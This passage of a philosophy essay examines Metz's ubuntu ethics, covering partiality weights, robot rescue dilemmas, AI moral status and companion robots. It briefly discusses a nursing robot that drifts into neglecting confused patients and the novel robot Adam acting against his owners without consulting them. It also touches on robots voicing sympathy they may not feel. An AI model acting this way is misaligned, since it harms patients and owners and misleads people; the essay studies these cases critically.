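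Consensus can't help directly with a choice the system has to make at once. Suppose it detects two emergencies at two in the morning, and the clinic has one ambulance. If the meeting agreed to put the most urgent case first, that rule settles the matter when one woman is in greater danger, but it doesn't determine who gets the ambulance when the danger is equal and one woman lives nearer while the other has three small children. The meeting could have told the system to leave such cases to the nurse on duty, but she may be delivering a baby and unable to answer.

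A developer might try to fill this gap by training the system to predict what the community would have agreed. But in Wiredu's account, people are bound by a compromise because they took part in the discussion and accepted the result, and nobody has accepted a predicted compromise, even if the prediction is accurate. The developer could ask the community to approve such predictions beforehand. That would give the predictions some authority, though the representatives would be agreeing to decisions they hadn't seen. The representatives could also review the night's choice at their next meeting and write a rule for similar cases.

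## Whether the principle settles conflicts between relationships

The clinic's meeting left one case open, in which two women are in equal danger at two in the morning, there is one ambulance, and the nurse can't answer. Metz criticizes the Golden Rule for being indeterminate when there isn't enough of a good for everyone, but his own principle doesn't seem to settle this case either. Both women have the capacity to commune, and their needs are equally urgent. The only other basis for choosing between them is the extra weight Metz gives to existing ties, and the dispatch system has no ties to anyone in either village. The nurse would have a tie if one of the women were her sister, but the community may not want her to act on it.

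Partiality is the extra moral weight given to people with whom one has ties. In Metz's version, this weight grows with the length and strength of the tie. Whether his principle resolves conflicts between relationships depends on how much weight a tie adds and what can override it.

### An order of considerations

In his 2025 reply to critics, Metz names four considerations that bear on these conflicts and cites pages of his 2022 book for most of them. He doesn't arrange them in a list, so the table reconstructs an order from his verdicts and marks which parts are inferences.

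| Consideration | Metz's position | Where he states it | Place in the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions | Normally nobody may treat innocent people in a very unfriendly way, even to produce more friendliness | Book, pp. 102–103 and 113–114; 2025 reply | Before ties: stated, in the cigarette case. Before status: inferred |
| Moral status | A person's urgent interests come before an animal's urgent interests, which come before a person's trivial ones | Book, pp. 160–163; 2025 reply | Combined with urgency: stated. Before ties: inferred |
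| Urgency | An intimate's moderate interests can come before a stranger's urgent ones, but trivial interests may not | 2025 reply | Weighed together with ties, with no strict priority: stated |
| Ties | An agent has some extra reason to meet the needs of those with whom she has communed | Book, pp. 117–120 and 220–221; 2025 reply | Last: inferred |

The inferred parts affect real choices. Suppose a fire traps Sipho's dog of twelve years and a delivery driver he has never met, and he can save only one. Metz ranks a person's urgent interests above an animal's and makes no exception for personal ties, so Sipho should presumably save the driver. Now suppose the dog is dying, and the driver has a cut that will scar unless somebody treats it soon. Metz's rules don't settle this case, as with the farmer's income and the chicken's life, and it is unclear whether twelve years of companionship would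 make the difference.

### How firm the restrictions are

Restrictions seem to come first, but the word "normally" allows exceptions. Metz (2011) defines a human right as a duty that holds even if breaking it would bring marginal gains in value or somewhat fewer violations of the same duty. This definition doesn't cover large gains. He is firmer later in the article, where he writes that only a stronger right can outweigh an innocent person's right against interference, but he doesn't rank the rights.

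Etieyibo's case of the firm that sells cigarettes to distant strangers tests this. Metz's verdict against the firm is convincing, but he sets the urgent interests of the smokers against the trivial interests of wealthy shareholders. Suppose instead that the firm's factory is the only large employer in a town, and many workers will lose their homes if it closes. The workers' interests aren't trivial, and they have long ties to the firm. Most people would probably still say the firm may not save these homes by selling something that kills its customers. Metz can agree if the restriction holds against benefits of this size, but the designer of an automated sales system would need to know when a situation stops being normal.

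The restriction also protects only innocent people, and Metz has left open what guilt changes. *For the Sake of the Friendship* (Metz 2010), an earlier article on why people should help each other, offers two explanations of why we need not aid an attacker. We might always have some reason to help him, but other reasons, such as self-defence, outweigh it. Or we might have a duty to help people only if they are innocent. Suppose a burglar attacks a robot's owner, then falls down the stairs and lies bleeding, no longer a threat to anyone. If there is always some reason to help, nothing now outweighs it, and the robot should stop the bleeding. If the duty covers only innocent people, the robot has no duty to help him.

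### Robots in the home and the hospital

Metz applies partiality to machines in his chapter for Okyere-Manu. He holds that a household robot should be hospitable to visitors, but should save the owner's mother before a visitor who isn't particularly close to the family. A utilitarian robot would estimate the value of each rescue and might choose the visitor if he is young and healthy and the mother is old and sick.

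Suppose smoke has filled the house, both people are unconscious, and the robot can carry only one of them. Leaving either behind is not an attack on anyone, so the restrictions don't obviously apply. The two have equal status and equally urgent needs, so the relationship decides the case in the mother's favor. The principle gives a clear answer, and most people would accept it.

Metz says the robot should do this "at least as a default", which allows for exceptions but doesn't name them. One might be a mother who abandoned the owner at birth. Metz reports that people traditionally gave priority to blood relations, but now more commonly give it to those with whom they have related communally for a long time or to a strong degree. On the newer view, an aunt who raised the owner should come before the mother who left. The robot would therefore need to know the family's history as well as who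 is related to whom.

The verdict also becomes less clear when the needs differ. Suppose the mother has sprained her wrist and the visitor has stopped breathing. Surely the robot should go to the visitor. But the mother's interest in having her wrist treated seems moderate, and Metz thinks an intimate's moderate interests can come before a stranger's urgent ones. He could answer that, given the tradition of hospitality, a guest in one's home is no longer a stranger. He could also say that letting a man die to treat a sprained wrist expresses indifference to his good, and so breaches the restriction on very unfriendly treatment. However, almost any failure to meet a stranger's urgent need could express indifference. If that is enough to breach the restriction, ties will decide very few cases.

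In the hospital case, a doctor who has looked after a patient for years programmes a robot to nurse him during his stay. Metz thinks it would be wrong for the doctor to let the robot disregard this patient whenever another doctor's patient had "marginally greater needs". This seems right, because a sick man can't rely on a nurse who leaves whenever someone else is slightly worse off. But the verdict covers only marginal differences. If the other patient is haemorrhaging and this one wants a glass of water, the robot should presumably go. Many choices on a busy ward fall between these two cases.

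It is also doubtful that the tie explains the verdict. Even if the doctor first met the patient this morning, she still seems to have a duty not to let the robot abandon him, because she has taken responsibility for his care. Metz notes in the same chapter that Kantians mainly explain duties to particular people by promises and the benefits of cooperation. This explanation fits the new patient better than the tie does, but it is a weaker account of the case of the mother in the fire.

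### A farming tool or a pair of shoes

In Etieyibo's other case, a parent can either send a stranger abroad something important, such as a textbook or a farming tool needed for subsistence, or give his own son a toy or new shoes. According to Metz, Etieyibo thinks the parent should help the stranger because the stranger's need is more pressing. On Etieyibo's alternative theory, people and firms should fundamentally meet the most urgent interests, regardless of whose they are. Metz grants that this theory easily accounts for the verdict.

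Metz replies that much depends on the details, such as whether the son has enough other toys, and whether his old shoes are worn through or so scruffy that people notice them at social functions. He argues that anyone who thinks these details matter already believes that something besides degree of need should decide who gets the benefit. This does not follow, because the details bear on how much the boy needs the shoes, and Etieyibo could ask about them too. Metz needs the further judgement that the parent may buy the shoes even though the stranger needs the tool more. Many parents would agree with him, and they regularly act on this judgement.

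Metz concludes that someone can have sufficient moral reason to meet the moderate interests of intimates before the urgent interests of strangers. This most naturally means that the parent may buy the shoes but doesn't have to, whereas Metz thinks it would be wrong not to save one's mother. The principle doesn't fail just because it leaves the parent a choice, since a permission is still a verdict. But it would have to specify how far the permission extends. There will always be another stranger in urgent need, and if the parent may put his son first every time, he might never help any of them.

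### How much a tie adds

A simple formula can show how much these verdicts leave open. It is only an illustration, and Metz doesn't use one:

score = need × (1 + k × tie)

Need runs from 0 to 10, and tie runs from 0 for a stranger to 1 for the closest relationship. k determines how much extra weight the closest tie adds. Whoever has the highest score gets the benefit. The 1 in the brackets represents the claim everybody has, however distant. This roughly matches the structure in Metz's 2010 article, where we have reason to help anyone capable of sharing with us and further reasons that come from relationships themselves. He treats both as pro tanto and says reasons of relationship may have to be weighed against others.

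Suppose the stranger who wants the farming tool has a need of 8 and a tie of 0, so his score is 8. The son has a tie of 1. If the shoes meet a moderate need of 4, the son's score is 4 × (1 + k), which is higher than 8 only if k is greater than 1. If the toy meets a trivial need of 1, his score is 1 + k, which is lower than 8 only if k is less than 7. Given these numbers, Metz's remarks about moderate and trivial interests imply that k lies between 1 and 7, but they don't determine its exact value.

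Two designers can choose different values of k from this range, reach opposite decisions, and both fairly claim to have followed Metz. Suppose the son would like a football, and the need is 2. If k is 2, his score is 6 and the stranger gets the tool, but if k is 6, his score is 14 and he gets the football.

The same weight, k, affects how many strangers it takes to outweigh a mother. Suppose everyone in the burning house has a need of 10, and the robot can save either the mother or five strangers. If it adds up the strangers' scores, their total is 50 and hers is 10 × (1 + k), so she comes first only if k exceeds 4. What Metz says about the son is consistent with values of k above and below 4. Metz might object to adding scores, since he rejects maximizing, but the number of people seems to matter in his case of the swerving car.

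A designer could also add a bonus for the tie instead of multiplying by it, so that the score is need + c × tie. To match Metz's remarks about the son, c must lie between 4 and 7. This formula gives the same results as the original for the shoes and the toy, but a different result when the robot must choose between saving the mother and saving two strangers from the fire. The strangers score 20 and the mother scores less than 17, so the robot saves the strangers. Under the original formula, the mother scores more than 20, so the robot saves her.

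The tie is also hard to measure. Metz mentions both length and strength, but a person may have a long but distant relationship with his brother and a short, intense one with a friend. Calcott and Earp add that some close relationships call for unequal care. We would blame a parent who didn't pack a sandwich for her small child, but not a child who didn't pack one for his parent. A single number for the tie between them would not reflect this difference.

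Metz could fairly reply that these numbers give a false impression of precision, and that a good parent doesn't consult a coefficient before buying shoes. A parent can manage without one. But a robot's choices over thousands of households will show a pattern that favours intimates to some extent even if nobody writes down a weight, and the designer is responsible for that pattern.

It would help if the weight of a relationship followed from the value of the capacity to commune. In 2010, Metz treated the relationship as a separate end. He argued that most people think it better to repair a broken friendship than to start a new one, even if both would bring equal pleasure, because having shared with someone gives us a reason to go on sharing with her. In his later book, he has to explain this through respect for the capacity. But the mother and the visitor both have that capacity and differ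 in their history with the owner, so Metz needs a further claim about how much history adds to what respect requires. His reply to Oyowe, that he had only one value and so had nothing to balance, is less convincing here because one person's need still has to be balanced against another's history.

The formula also leaves out the agent herself. Molefe argues that a theory based on relationships with others can't give proper weight to agent-related partiality, the priority people may give to themselves and their own projects. Metz allows the owner of a care robot to put her sickly child ahead of herself when she sets whom it saves first in a fire. It is less clear whether she may also put herself ahead of a visitor. A duty to herself might justify that choice, but, as with the hermit, Metz doesn't say how to balance this duty against duties to others.

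### Whose ties count

Before a robot can give weight to relationships, somebody has to decide whose relationships it should consider. Metz's chapter for Okyere-Manu assigns the duties to the people behind the machine, but Metz must mean that the designer should build a robot that acts on the owner's relationships. If the designer's relationships counted instead, the robot might abandon the owner's mother, whom the designer has probably never met, to help the designer's visiting brother, which would be absurd.

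This works for an owner who lives alone. Suppose instead that a married couple own the robot together, and both of their mothers are in the house when it catches fire. Each spouse's ties favour their own mother. The robot could average the ties, but the result would depend on which spouse is closer to the other's mother. It could also choose at random.

In the hospital example, Metz relies on the ties of the doctor who programmed the robot. But the robot may belong to the hospital, which has a relationship with every patient. If two doctors share the robot, each has a reason to want it to favour her own patients. The hospital would probably tell it to ignore both doctors' preferences and go where the need is greatest. Metz himself says in the chapter that it would be patently unjust for officials to use government resources to benefit their families at the expense of the general welfare.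 A robot in a public hospital is a government resource, so the doctor's tie may count for much less there than in a private practice.

The choice also matters for the size of the weight. Suppose the doctor's tie to her patient is 0.3. If k is 6, the robot will attend to her patient with a need of 3 before someone with a need of 8, because 3 × 2.8 is 8.4, although the difference in need is far from marginal. If k is 1.5, her patient scores 4.35, and the robot attends to the other person first. A weight that suits a family may therefore be far too high for a ward, even if the designer allows for the weaker tie.

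One could count the robot's own ties, since it may have nursed the mother for years, but this would assume that a machine can have ties of the relevant kind. It would also give odd results for software that many people use at once. Calcott and Earp observe that millions of people could commune with an AI agent simultaneously, so its ties might give it little reason to prefer one user over another, while people who had never used it would come last.

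### Opposite verdicts on enhancement

People who apply Metz's principle also disagree about biotechnological enhancement, by which Metz means genetic modifications that would give people benefits far beyond the human norm. In his book, he argued that there is a pro tanto reason against such modifications because they would tend to put distance between people. If a minority had vastly superior intelligence, it would be harder for everyone to share a life, much as it is when a minority has most of the wealth.

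Cordeiro-Rodrigues and Ewuoso (2023) argue that Metz's ethic in fact justifies enhancement. By Metz's account, they claim that a society could avoid distance between enhanced and unenhanced people by giving everyone the same enhancements. Metz answers that the state could ensure this only by requiring the enhancements for every embryo, and that denying parents a say in what their children will be like would be uncooperative. If parents had a say, some would refuse, and the inequality would return.

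Metz's answer puts cooperation with today's parents ahead of closeness among their children. Both are communal considerations, and he doesn't explain why cooperation should weigh more. Many states require even unwilling parents to educate their children, and few people regard this as a serious failure to cooperate. Cordeiro-Rodrigues and Ewuoso also object that Metz's reasoning would forbid inequalities that come from education. Metz says he owes them a reply but lacks the space to give one.

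They also argue that some enhancements could improve people's moral dispositions. People might come to take more pleasure in being part of a "we", join in more shared projects, and help others more often out of sympathy. It is hard to see how this would distance them from each other. Calcott and Earp's suggestion about MDMA and psychedelics relies on the same idea.

Metz replies that people might feel alienated from someone with a nearly pure nature, like the popular image of Mother Teresa. This objection is weak because it would count equally against a person who became that good through her own efforts. He also argues that an enhanced person would deserve less credit for acting well, because the enhancer had steered her behaviour. Enhancing her might even degrade her, by sacrificing some of her capacity for virtue to get better conduct. Finally, he repeats his point about the spouse on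 drugs, that less free relationships would be worse.

The last reply resembles an example from Metz's 2010 article. He imagined two equally happy marriages, one in which the spouses are satisfied only because they take "happy pills" and one in which they go out of their way to make each other feel good. He expected virtually everyone to prefer the second. But moral enhancement would lead spouses to go out of their way for each other, so it wouldn't simply replace the sharing with a pleasant feeling. The example shows that we want more than happiness from a marriage, but not that the spouses' kindness must have developed without help.

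These disagreements alone don't show that the principle is indeterminate, since one side may be mistaken. But Metz and his critics could agree about every effect of an enhancement and still disagree about whether to allow it. The critics think that valuing the capacity to commune gives us reason to strengthen it, while Metz thinks that respecting the capacity includes leaving its use up to the person. To settle the matter, he would have to build that freedom into the principle and say how much weight it has relative to communal feeling.

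### Trade-offs without an algorithm

Metz accepts a similar gap in environmental ethics. He has "no algorithm" for deciding whether to kill a predator that helps keep an ecosystem stable, and he notes that people often have to make such choices with imperfect information.

Better information would solve part of this problem. Suppose ecologists knew that shooting a leopard would save thirty antelope this year but cause fifty to die over the next decade, as the herds overgrazed the land. If only the number of antelope mattered, the ranger should leave the leopard alone. But suppose the leopard also kills calves that belong to a herder the ranger has known all his life. Even with an exact forecast, the ranger would have to compare his neighbour's livelihood with the lives of antelope and decide how much their friendship should count.

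### Whether other theories need less judgement

Metz could reply that every plausible moral theory requires judgement. Utilitarians have to predict the consequences of an act far into the future, and his chapter for Okyere-Manu cites a paper expressing doubt that anyone could give a machine enough information to do this. They also have to choose an account of well-being. Metz complains that Etieyibo defends utilitarianism in the cigarette case by switching from preference satisfaction to pleasure. Kantians have to decide what to do when someone can keep only one of two promises, and respect for autonomy doesn't provide a scale for comparing them.

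This is a good reply to a Kantian who claims to have a more determinate theory, but it is less effective against a utilitarian. Once she has chosen an account of well-being and knows how much each option would affect everyone, her theory entails a verdict, even if that verdict is a tie. She needs judgement to estimate the facts, but Metz would still need it to decide between the football and the farming tool even if he knew everyone's needs and the full history of every relationship.

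However, being determinate doesn't make utilitarianism true. Etieyibo's theory is also more determinate than Metz's, because it in effect sets k at zero. Utilitarianism and Etieyibo's theory avoid the problem of weighing ties by giving them no weight of their own. Someone who is sure she should save her mother before an equally needy stranger has good reason to reject them, even if she can't say exactly how much more her mother's claim weighs. Perhaps morality leaves some of these choices open, but Metz can't rely on this too heavily, since he faults the Golden Rule for leaving such choices open.

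The principle can still rule out bad answers without selecting a single good one. Metz's 2011 discussion of land reform is an example. At the end of apartheid, white people made up about 10 per cent of South Africa's population and held nearly 90 per cent of the land. Metz had heard some white people argue that they owed nothing, because black people would have been poorer if whites had never come. He had heard some black people argue that the state should take the land back at once, even at great economic cost.

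Metz rejects both views. He argues that the right comparison is with what would have happened if whites had met their obligations on arrival, for example by sharing their technology, the profits from mining, and political power. But the state may seize land only if doing so is likely to help the people who lost out, because seizure is unfriendly. Metz doubts that a sudden mass seizure would help them, since new farmers need finance and training. His argument excludes two popular answers but doesn't determine how much land to transfer each year. He offers his own suggestions, such as limiting land ownership to perhaps 75 years, only as a broad outline.

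A robot's manufacturer could use the principle in a similar way. It could rule out giving ties no weight, or so much weight that the robot puts a son's toy before a stranger's livelihood, and let each household choose a setting between these limits. The owner would then supply the judgement that Metz leaves to the agent. But a high setting could lead to a visitor's death, and the visitor may not know that the robot has such a setting.

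## Whether an AI system can meet a principle about attitudes

When the household robot carries the owner's mother out of the fire, it does what Metz thinks it should, but it probably feels no concern for her. This is a problem because much of Metz's theory concerns attitudes. A communal relationship has eight parts. A robot can plainly coordinate with people and act to improve their condition, and its sensors may give it something like attention. The other parts concern how someone thinks, feels and is motivated. People who commune enjoy belonging together, sympathize with each other, and help for the other's sake. If a machine can do none of this, it can't commune with anyone, however well it behaves.

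A defender could say that the principle applies to the machine's designers, who do have attitudes. She could instead say that right action requires only certain behaviour, and that the attitudes matter for good character. Or she could argue that a machine could have the attitudes.

### The people behind the machine

In his chapter for Okyere-Manu, Metz argues that we can ask how to program a machine without presuming that it is a moral agent. If a self-driving car doesn't stop for pedestrians, he holds the person who made it culpable rather than the car. He then refines this, saying that the culprit is whoever let the car onto the street, if she knew how it was made or had a duty to know.

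The careful version matters for machines that learn. Suppose a nursing robot gradually learns to visit confused patients last because they complain less. No engineer wrote that rule. If the hospital ignored advice to check the robot's records every week, somebody had a duty to know and is responsible. If nobody could have foreseen the change or noticed it in time, the patients have suffered neglect but nobody has wronged them. We already accept that some accidents harm people without anyone having wronged them, though a hospital could use this reasoning as an excuse for not checking the records.

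Responsibility is also hard to assign when hundreds of people build a system and none of them is unfriendly. Mary Carman, a philosopher of emotion, raised a similar worry about unjust institutions and suggested treating institutions as quasi-agents. Metz welcomes the suggestion in his 2025 reply to critics. An institution has no natural capacity to relate, but its members do, and their choices produce the maxims on which it acts. A company could therefore disrespect patients by releasing a careless robot, even if no employee feels contempt for them.

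Carman's idea gives better support to blaming the company than to blaming the robot. People's choices shape how both of them act, which is a reason to call the robot a quasi-agent too. But only the company is made up of people who can commune, and training may give the robot habits that nobody chose.

Even if designers are responsible for meeting the principle, they still have to work out what to build. A designer may sympathize deeply with patients, but the AI system on the ward at night will act without her and may feel nothing. She needs to know what the principle requires of its conduct.

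### Acting rightly without the attitudes

Metz distinguishes thin respect, which right action requires, from thick respect, which virtue requires. Thin respect mainly means acting in ways that treat others as important for their own sake. Thick respect means holding the attitudes that go with this, such as believing that another person has the highest value on Earth, and perhaps expressing them in one's actions. Metz uses the distinction to explain why the peacekeeper who shoots the attackers acts permissibly even if he feels no anger.

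Metz doesn't apply the distinction to machines, but it is natural to infer that a robot could show thin respect by not deceiving, coercing or neglecting patients, even if it felt nothing for them. It would display no virtue. If it isn't a moral agent, then strictly speaking we can say only that its conduct fits the principle, though that may be all a designer needs.

The inference goes beyond Metz's example, which shows only that an action can be right without anger, not that it can be right without any attitudes at all. The peacekeeper lacks one emotion on one occasion and presumably still believes that the woman matters, whereas the robot may have no beliefs about anybody's value.

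Much of the principle's relational content would remain even if it did not require attitudes. Metz requires respect for people's capacity to commune, and a robot can avoid damaging that capacity. It can also help people commune with each other, for example by driving a widower to choir practice. These duties are relational because of what they protect, regardless of the robot's internal states.

However, Metz also thinks that people should commune with others themselves. A robot without attitudes can't do this, because motive is part of the definition of both identity and solidarity. If it adapts its work to a patient's wishes and makes her more comfortable without caring about her, it has only the outward behavior of the relationship. Metz says that "ought implies can" would be central to his answer about people who are unable to enter communal relationships, and the same principle could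 apply to robots. But then a robot has fewer duties than the nurse it replaces, and the hospital has removed someone who could have communed with the patient.

Excluding motive from right action raises a further difficulty, because Metz's list of wrongs includes creating wealth from selfish motives. Suppose two grocers charge the same prices and treat customers equally well, but one cares about them and the other only about profit. If right action depends on behaviour alone, the selfish grocer does nothing wrong, and the theory loses one of the judgements that supported it. But if motive matters, the robot's lack of concern might also count against it.

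Metz could answer that a selfish motive makes an act wrong but the absence of any motive does not. This would clear the robot, but he also calls an act unfriendly if it expresses indifference to another's good, and a robot without attitudes is indifferent to everyone. Perhaps an act expresses indifference only if a caring person wouldn't have done it. A robot that promptly brings a thirsty patient water would pass by this test, but so would the selfish grocer, as long as he keeps behaving like the other grocer.

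### The same help with and without sympathy

Suppose two nursing robots look after Mrs Naidoo on alternate days while she recovers from a stroke. Both notice when she is cold, ask after her daughter, and wait while she searches for a word. One of them sympathizes with her, and the other has only learned which actions help. Mrs Naidoo can't tell them apart, and she recovers equally well with either.

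Both robots show thin respect, but she can have a communal relationship only with the one that sympathizes. If she learned that the other did not sympathize, she could reasonably feel that she had been wrong about something important, even though the care she received had been excellent. Metz should agree, given what he says about a spouse on drugs.

Only the sympathetic robot could truthfully tell Mrs Naidoo, "I was worried about you last night." Thin respect forbids deceiving her, so a designer who doesn't know whether a robot worries has a reason to stop it from claiming to. Even a rule about behaviour therefore depends partly on the machine's attitudes.

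In practice, sympathy might also affect the care. Engineers can test only some situations, and two robots that behave identically in every test may behave differently in a new one. A robot that really cared about Mrs Naidoo would have a reason to look for a good response. But caring doesn't guarantee competence, and a robot without sympathy could be better at recognizing a second stroke.

Even the sympathetic robot might not satisfy Metz. His complaint that moral enhancement steers people applies more strongly to the robot, since its sympathy comes entirely from its makers. But parents also shape their children's sympathies, so Metz would have to explain how programming a robot to care differs from raising a child to care.

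### Whether a machine could be a subject

A robot that sympathized in this way would have much of what Metz requires of a subject of communal relationships, and his theory gives such subjects full moral status. Wareham argues in *Artificial Intelligence and African Conceptions of Personhood* (2023, first published in 2021) that an AI could in principle have this status.

Wareham calls this status "threshold personhood" to distinguish it from the personhood that people achieve through good character. President Kaunda of Zambia meant the second kind when he called Margaret Thatcher "truly a person".

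Some African accounts make being human both necessary and sufficient for threshold personhood, a view Wareham calls "anthropocentrism in principle". This view would exclude any AI, even one that duplicated all human functioning and experience. Wareham rejects it as arbitrary, partly because it can't explain why it would be worse to save a baby born without a brain if doing so caused the death of a normally functioning human.

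He thinks Metz's account is anthropocentric only in practice. Currently, human beings are the only clear subjects, and we find it easiest to identify with other human beings. A being's status also depends on whether it can commune with us rather than with its own kind. None of this excludes machines by definition. The phrase "biological constitution" might exclude them if Metz means it literally, but requiring living tissue would be open to Wareham's charge of arbitrariness.

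Wareham imagines that scientists reverse-engineer a human brain and produce a being that behaves just like a human. It appears to sympathize with people and to feel that it belongs with them. His example is the European Union's Human Brain Project, which aimed to reverse-engineer the brain by 2023 but ended that year without doing so. He claims that we should recognize such a being as a person if we met it, but not that anyone will succeed in creating one.

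The obvious objection is that the machine would only simulate sympathy. The philosophers Ned Block and John Searle argued that a computer can produce the right outputs without understanding anything. Wareham points out that their arguments concern machines, while future AI might be partly organic. For machines, he relies on Mark Bedau's claim that, to pass for human in conversation, an unthinking device would have to store more pieces of information than the universe has particles. He concludes that a machine that consistently appears to care about us probably does.

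This conclusion is too strong. Bedau's number is plausible for a device that stores a reply to every possible conversation, but language models generate replies that nobody has stored. Developers train them on huge amounts of human writing, which includes a great deal of sympathy. A model can therefore sound sympathetic without an impossible memory, and we can't infer from this alone whether it feels anything. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) treats sentience and consciousness as "epistemically inaccessible" in computational systems, meaning that we can't verify them.

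Wareham also argues from caution that it is worse to deny full status to a being that has it than to grant it to one that doesn't. Slavery, for example, was worse than the ancient Egyptians' veneration of cats. This is a good reason not to be cruel to a machine that might feel, but a weaker reason to treat it as our equal. If a nursing robot were granted full status, a firefighter who could save either the robot or a patient would have no reason based on status to choose the patient. If the robot in fact felt nothing, the patient could die because of this mistake.

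Xu (2025), in *An Afro-Communitarian Relational Theory of AI's Moral Status*, goes further than Wareham and argues that some AI can be both a subject and an object of communion, with a moral status that depends on its communal capacities, because AI can behave morally and have moral dispositions to act. But Metz requires a subject to sympathize as well as to act well. A disposition to help would make a robot good at showing thin respect, and Xu would need a further argument to show that it also feels sympathy.

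Darrel Moellendorf suggested in 2023 that wolves and orcas can cooperate with us. In his 2025 reply, Metz made the standard for cooperation more demanding, requiring an agent to be aware of another's mind as distinct from its own and to restrict its own inclinations to advance the other's ends. He doubts that wolves and orcas do this, though chimpanzees may be rudimentary subjects. A robot might model what a patient wants very accurately, but if it wants nothing for itself, it has no inclinations to restrict and so cannot cooperate in Metz's sense.

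The psychologist Anat Perry makes a related point, which Calcott and Earp use in their review of Metz's book. Human attention is limited, so a friend who spends an evening listening to you has chosen you over other people and activities. Perry thinks empathy gets part of its value from this choice. An AI that can talk to millions of people at once gives up nothing by talking to you. This seems right about some of empathy's value, though a patient in pain may care more about whether anyone understands her than about what that person gives up to listen. The argument also doesn't apply to every machine, since a robot with one body can't sit with two patients at once.

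### Whether people can befriend a machine

Metz's theory also requires a person to be an object of communal relationships, so for a machine to qualify, human beings must be able to identify with it and act for its good. Wareham argues that they can. He points out that viewers pity the robot in the film *Chappie* and share the anger of Maeve, an android in the series *Westworld*, and that outside fiction people already treat robots as companions and sometimes as romantic partners. He adds that the affection can be one-sided, because the object of a communal relationship need not return it.

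The fictional evidence is weak. A human actress plays Maeve, and the writers show that she suffers, so viewers are responding to a character who has the feelings in question. Soldiers' treatment of bomb-disposal robots in Iraq is better evidence. *The Moral Standing of Social Robots* (Jecker, Atuire and Ajei, 2022) cites reports that soldiers gave damaged robots medals, organized missions to retrieve them, and held funerals for them. These soldiers apparently came to think of the robots as part of a "we".

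But to exhibit solidarity with something, you have to be able to make its life go better. Metz limits moral status to beings that have intentions and a good of their own, and he isn't sure that spiders qualify. The soldiers could repair a robot, but it is doubtful that they could benefit it. Calcott and Earp write that chatbots have perhaps already become objects of friendliness for some users, but feeling friendly towards a chatbot doesn't show that it has any interests for a friend to serve. Coates thinks Metz's theory, properly understood, gives moral status even to inanimate members of the "web of life". He has natural entities in mind, though, and it is unclear whether a robot would count.

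If a machine were both a subject and an object, its designers could no longer treat it as a tool. Wareham infers that creating such a being would raise moral concerns like those about bringing a child into the world. He wants researchers to explain beforehand how people would welcome it into relationships of identity and solidarity, especially since many people might fear or envy it.

### Klara and Adam

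Jecker, Atuire and Ajei avoid the question about inner states by denying that personhood requires sentience. They compare two robots from novels. In Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, Klara is the devoted companion of a sick girl, whose family comes to love Klara. In Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me*, Adam is sentient and brilliant. He reports one of his owners, Miranda, for lying in court to convict the man who raped her friend. He also gives his owners' money to charity, which helps to ruin their plan to adopt a little boy.

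Jecker and colleagues hold that Klara is a person by ubuntu's standards and Adam is not. In their view, personhood requires both communing with others and having pro-social virtues, such as loyalty and generosity, and the two together are sufficient. They cite Darian Meacham and Matthew Studley's view that care depends on expressive behaviour, whatever the carer feels. Jecker and colleagues think a robot could be virtuous without having any feelings, which is almost the reverse of Metz's view that attitudes matter most for virtue.

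Klara is a poor test of their view because she narrates the novel. Readers learn what she hopes for and worries about, so they may regard her as a person because of her inner life, which the view treats as unnecessary for personhood. A better test would be a robot that did everything Klara does but that we knew felt nothing. Jecker and colleagues also describe ancestors as non-sentient and point out that Africans recognize duties to them. But people who consult their ancestors usually believe that the ancestors hear them.

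The philosopher John-Stewart Gordon disagrees about Adam. In *The African Relational Account of Social Robots* (2022), he is inclined to think that robots like those in the novels would be entitled to moral and legal personhood, though perhaps only in the distant future. He thinks Adam was right to report a lie, and that a framework that denies Adam is a person is "deeply wrong". Jecker and colleagues reply in *Two Steps Forward* (2022) that Adam betrayed the people who had taken him in and gave them no chance to discuss what he should do.

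This may be a fair criticism of Adam's behaviour, but it doesn't show that he has a lower moral status. A human lodger who did the same would be disloyal, but nobody would infer that his landlady may hit him with a hammer, as Miranda's partner hits Adam. Jecker and colleagues also condemn the attack and say that Adam is not a mere object. Metz handles the case more easily by separating moral status from virtue. On his account, if Adam can identify and sympathize with people, he has full moral status however badly he uses that ability.

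Jecker and colleagues also hold that people should save a human being before a robot, other things being equal, even if the robot relates to others better than any human could. Gordon calls this arbitrary. Jecker and colleagues reply that being human connects us to other human beings, which gives us a reason to save them that aliens would lack. But they also think robots should save humans before other robots, and this reply can't explain why, because robots aren't human. In their original article, they rejected an appeal to special ties within a species because it would let robots favour each other.

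Other relational theorists reject the search for inner properties. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, criticize the traditional reliance on properties such as rationality and sentience, which tends to leave out animals, marginalized people and robots. Metz's theory is relational in a different sense, because the capacity to commune is a property of the individual. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Research on the moral status of social robots based on relational continuity*, find shortcomings in both property-based and relational standards.

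At the end of Ishiguro's novel, Klara has done her work and sits in a junkyard among scrap and other robots. If her moral standing depended on her current relationships, she would have almost none left. The same would be true of the prisoner in solitary confinement whose case led Metz to base dignity on a capacity. On Metz's theory, Klara would still have full moral status if she really can sympathize with people and belong with them.

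## Ubuntu verdicts on social robots and AI companions

Whatever Klara's moral status, parents who buy a robot friend for a sick child will also want to know how living with it affects the child. Several writers have used ubuntu to answer this kind of question. If ubuntu gave determinate guidance about companion robots and chatbots, these writers should reach much the same verdict for compatible reasons.

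### Chuck and Harmony

*Ethical concerns with replacing human relations with humanoid robots* (Friedman, 2022) begins with Chuck, a Texan in a 2019 documentary who is trying to start a romance with a humanoid robot called Harmony. They have coffee in the morning, talk around a campfire and take a road trip. Friedman assumes ubuntu without defending it, and uses the version in which our main task is to become more fully human.

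The first premise is that people become more fully human through humane relations with other human beings. Friedman takes the term "humane relations" from Ramose and picks out three features: human equality, reciprocity and solidarity.

The second premise is that nobody can have humane relations with today's humanoid robots. Chuck and Harmony aren't equals, because she isn't biologically human, has no capacity for love or self-criticism, and exists for her owner's use. The philosopher John Danaher has suggested that robots might one day match our powers. Friedman cites the reply that friends also need equal moral standing, which is hard to imagine while one can buy and sell the other. The relationship also lacks reciprocity, because Chuck may care about Harmony but she only simulates caring about him. He might also feel solidarity with her, but she has no emotions to invest in him.

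It follows that Chuck can't become more fully human through Harmony. He can't do so by growing tomatoes either, so this isn't yet an objection to Harmony. Friedman therefore adds that someone who regularly spends time with a robot may see much less of other people. She relies on the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who argues that we have finite time and attention for social relationships. If Shutte is right that our deepest obligation is to enter more and more deeply into community, a man who gives this time to a robot is failing in that obligation.

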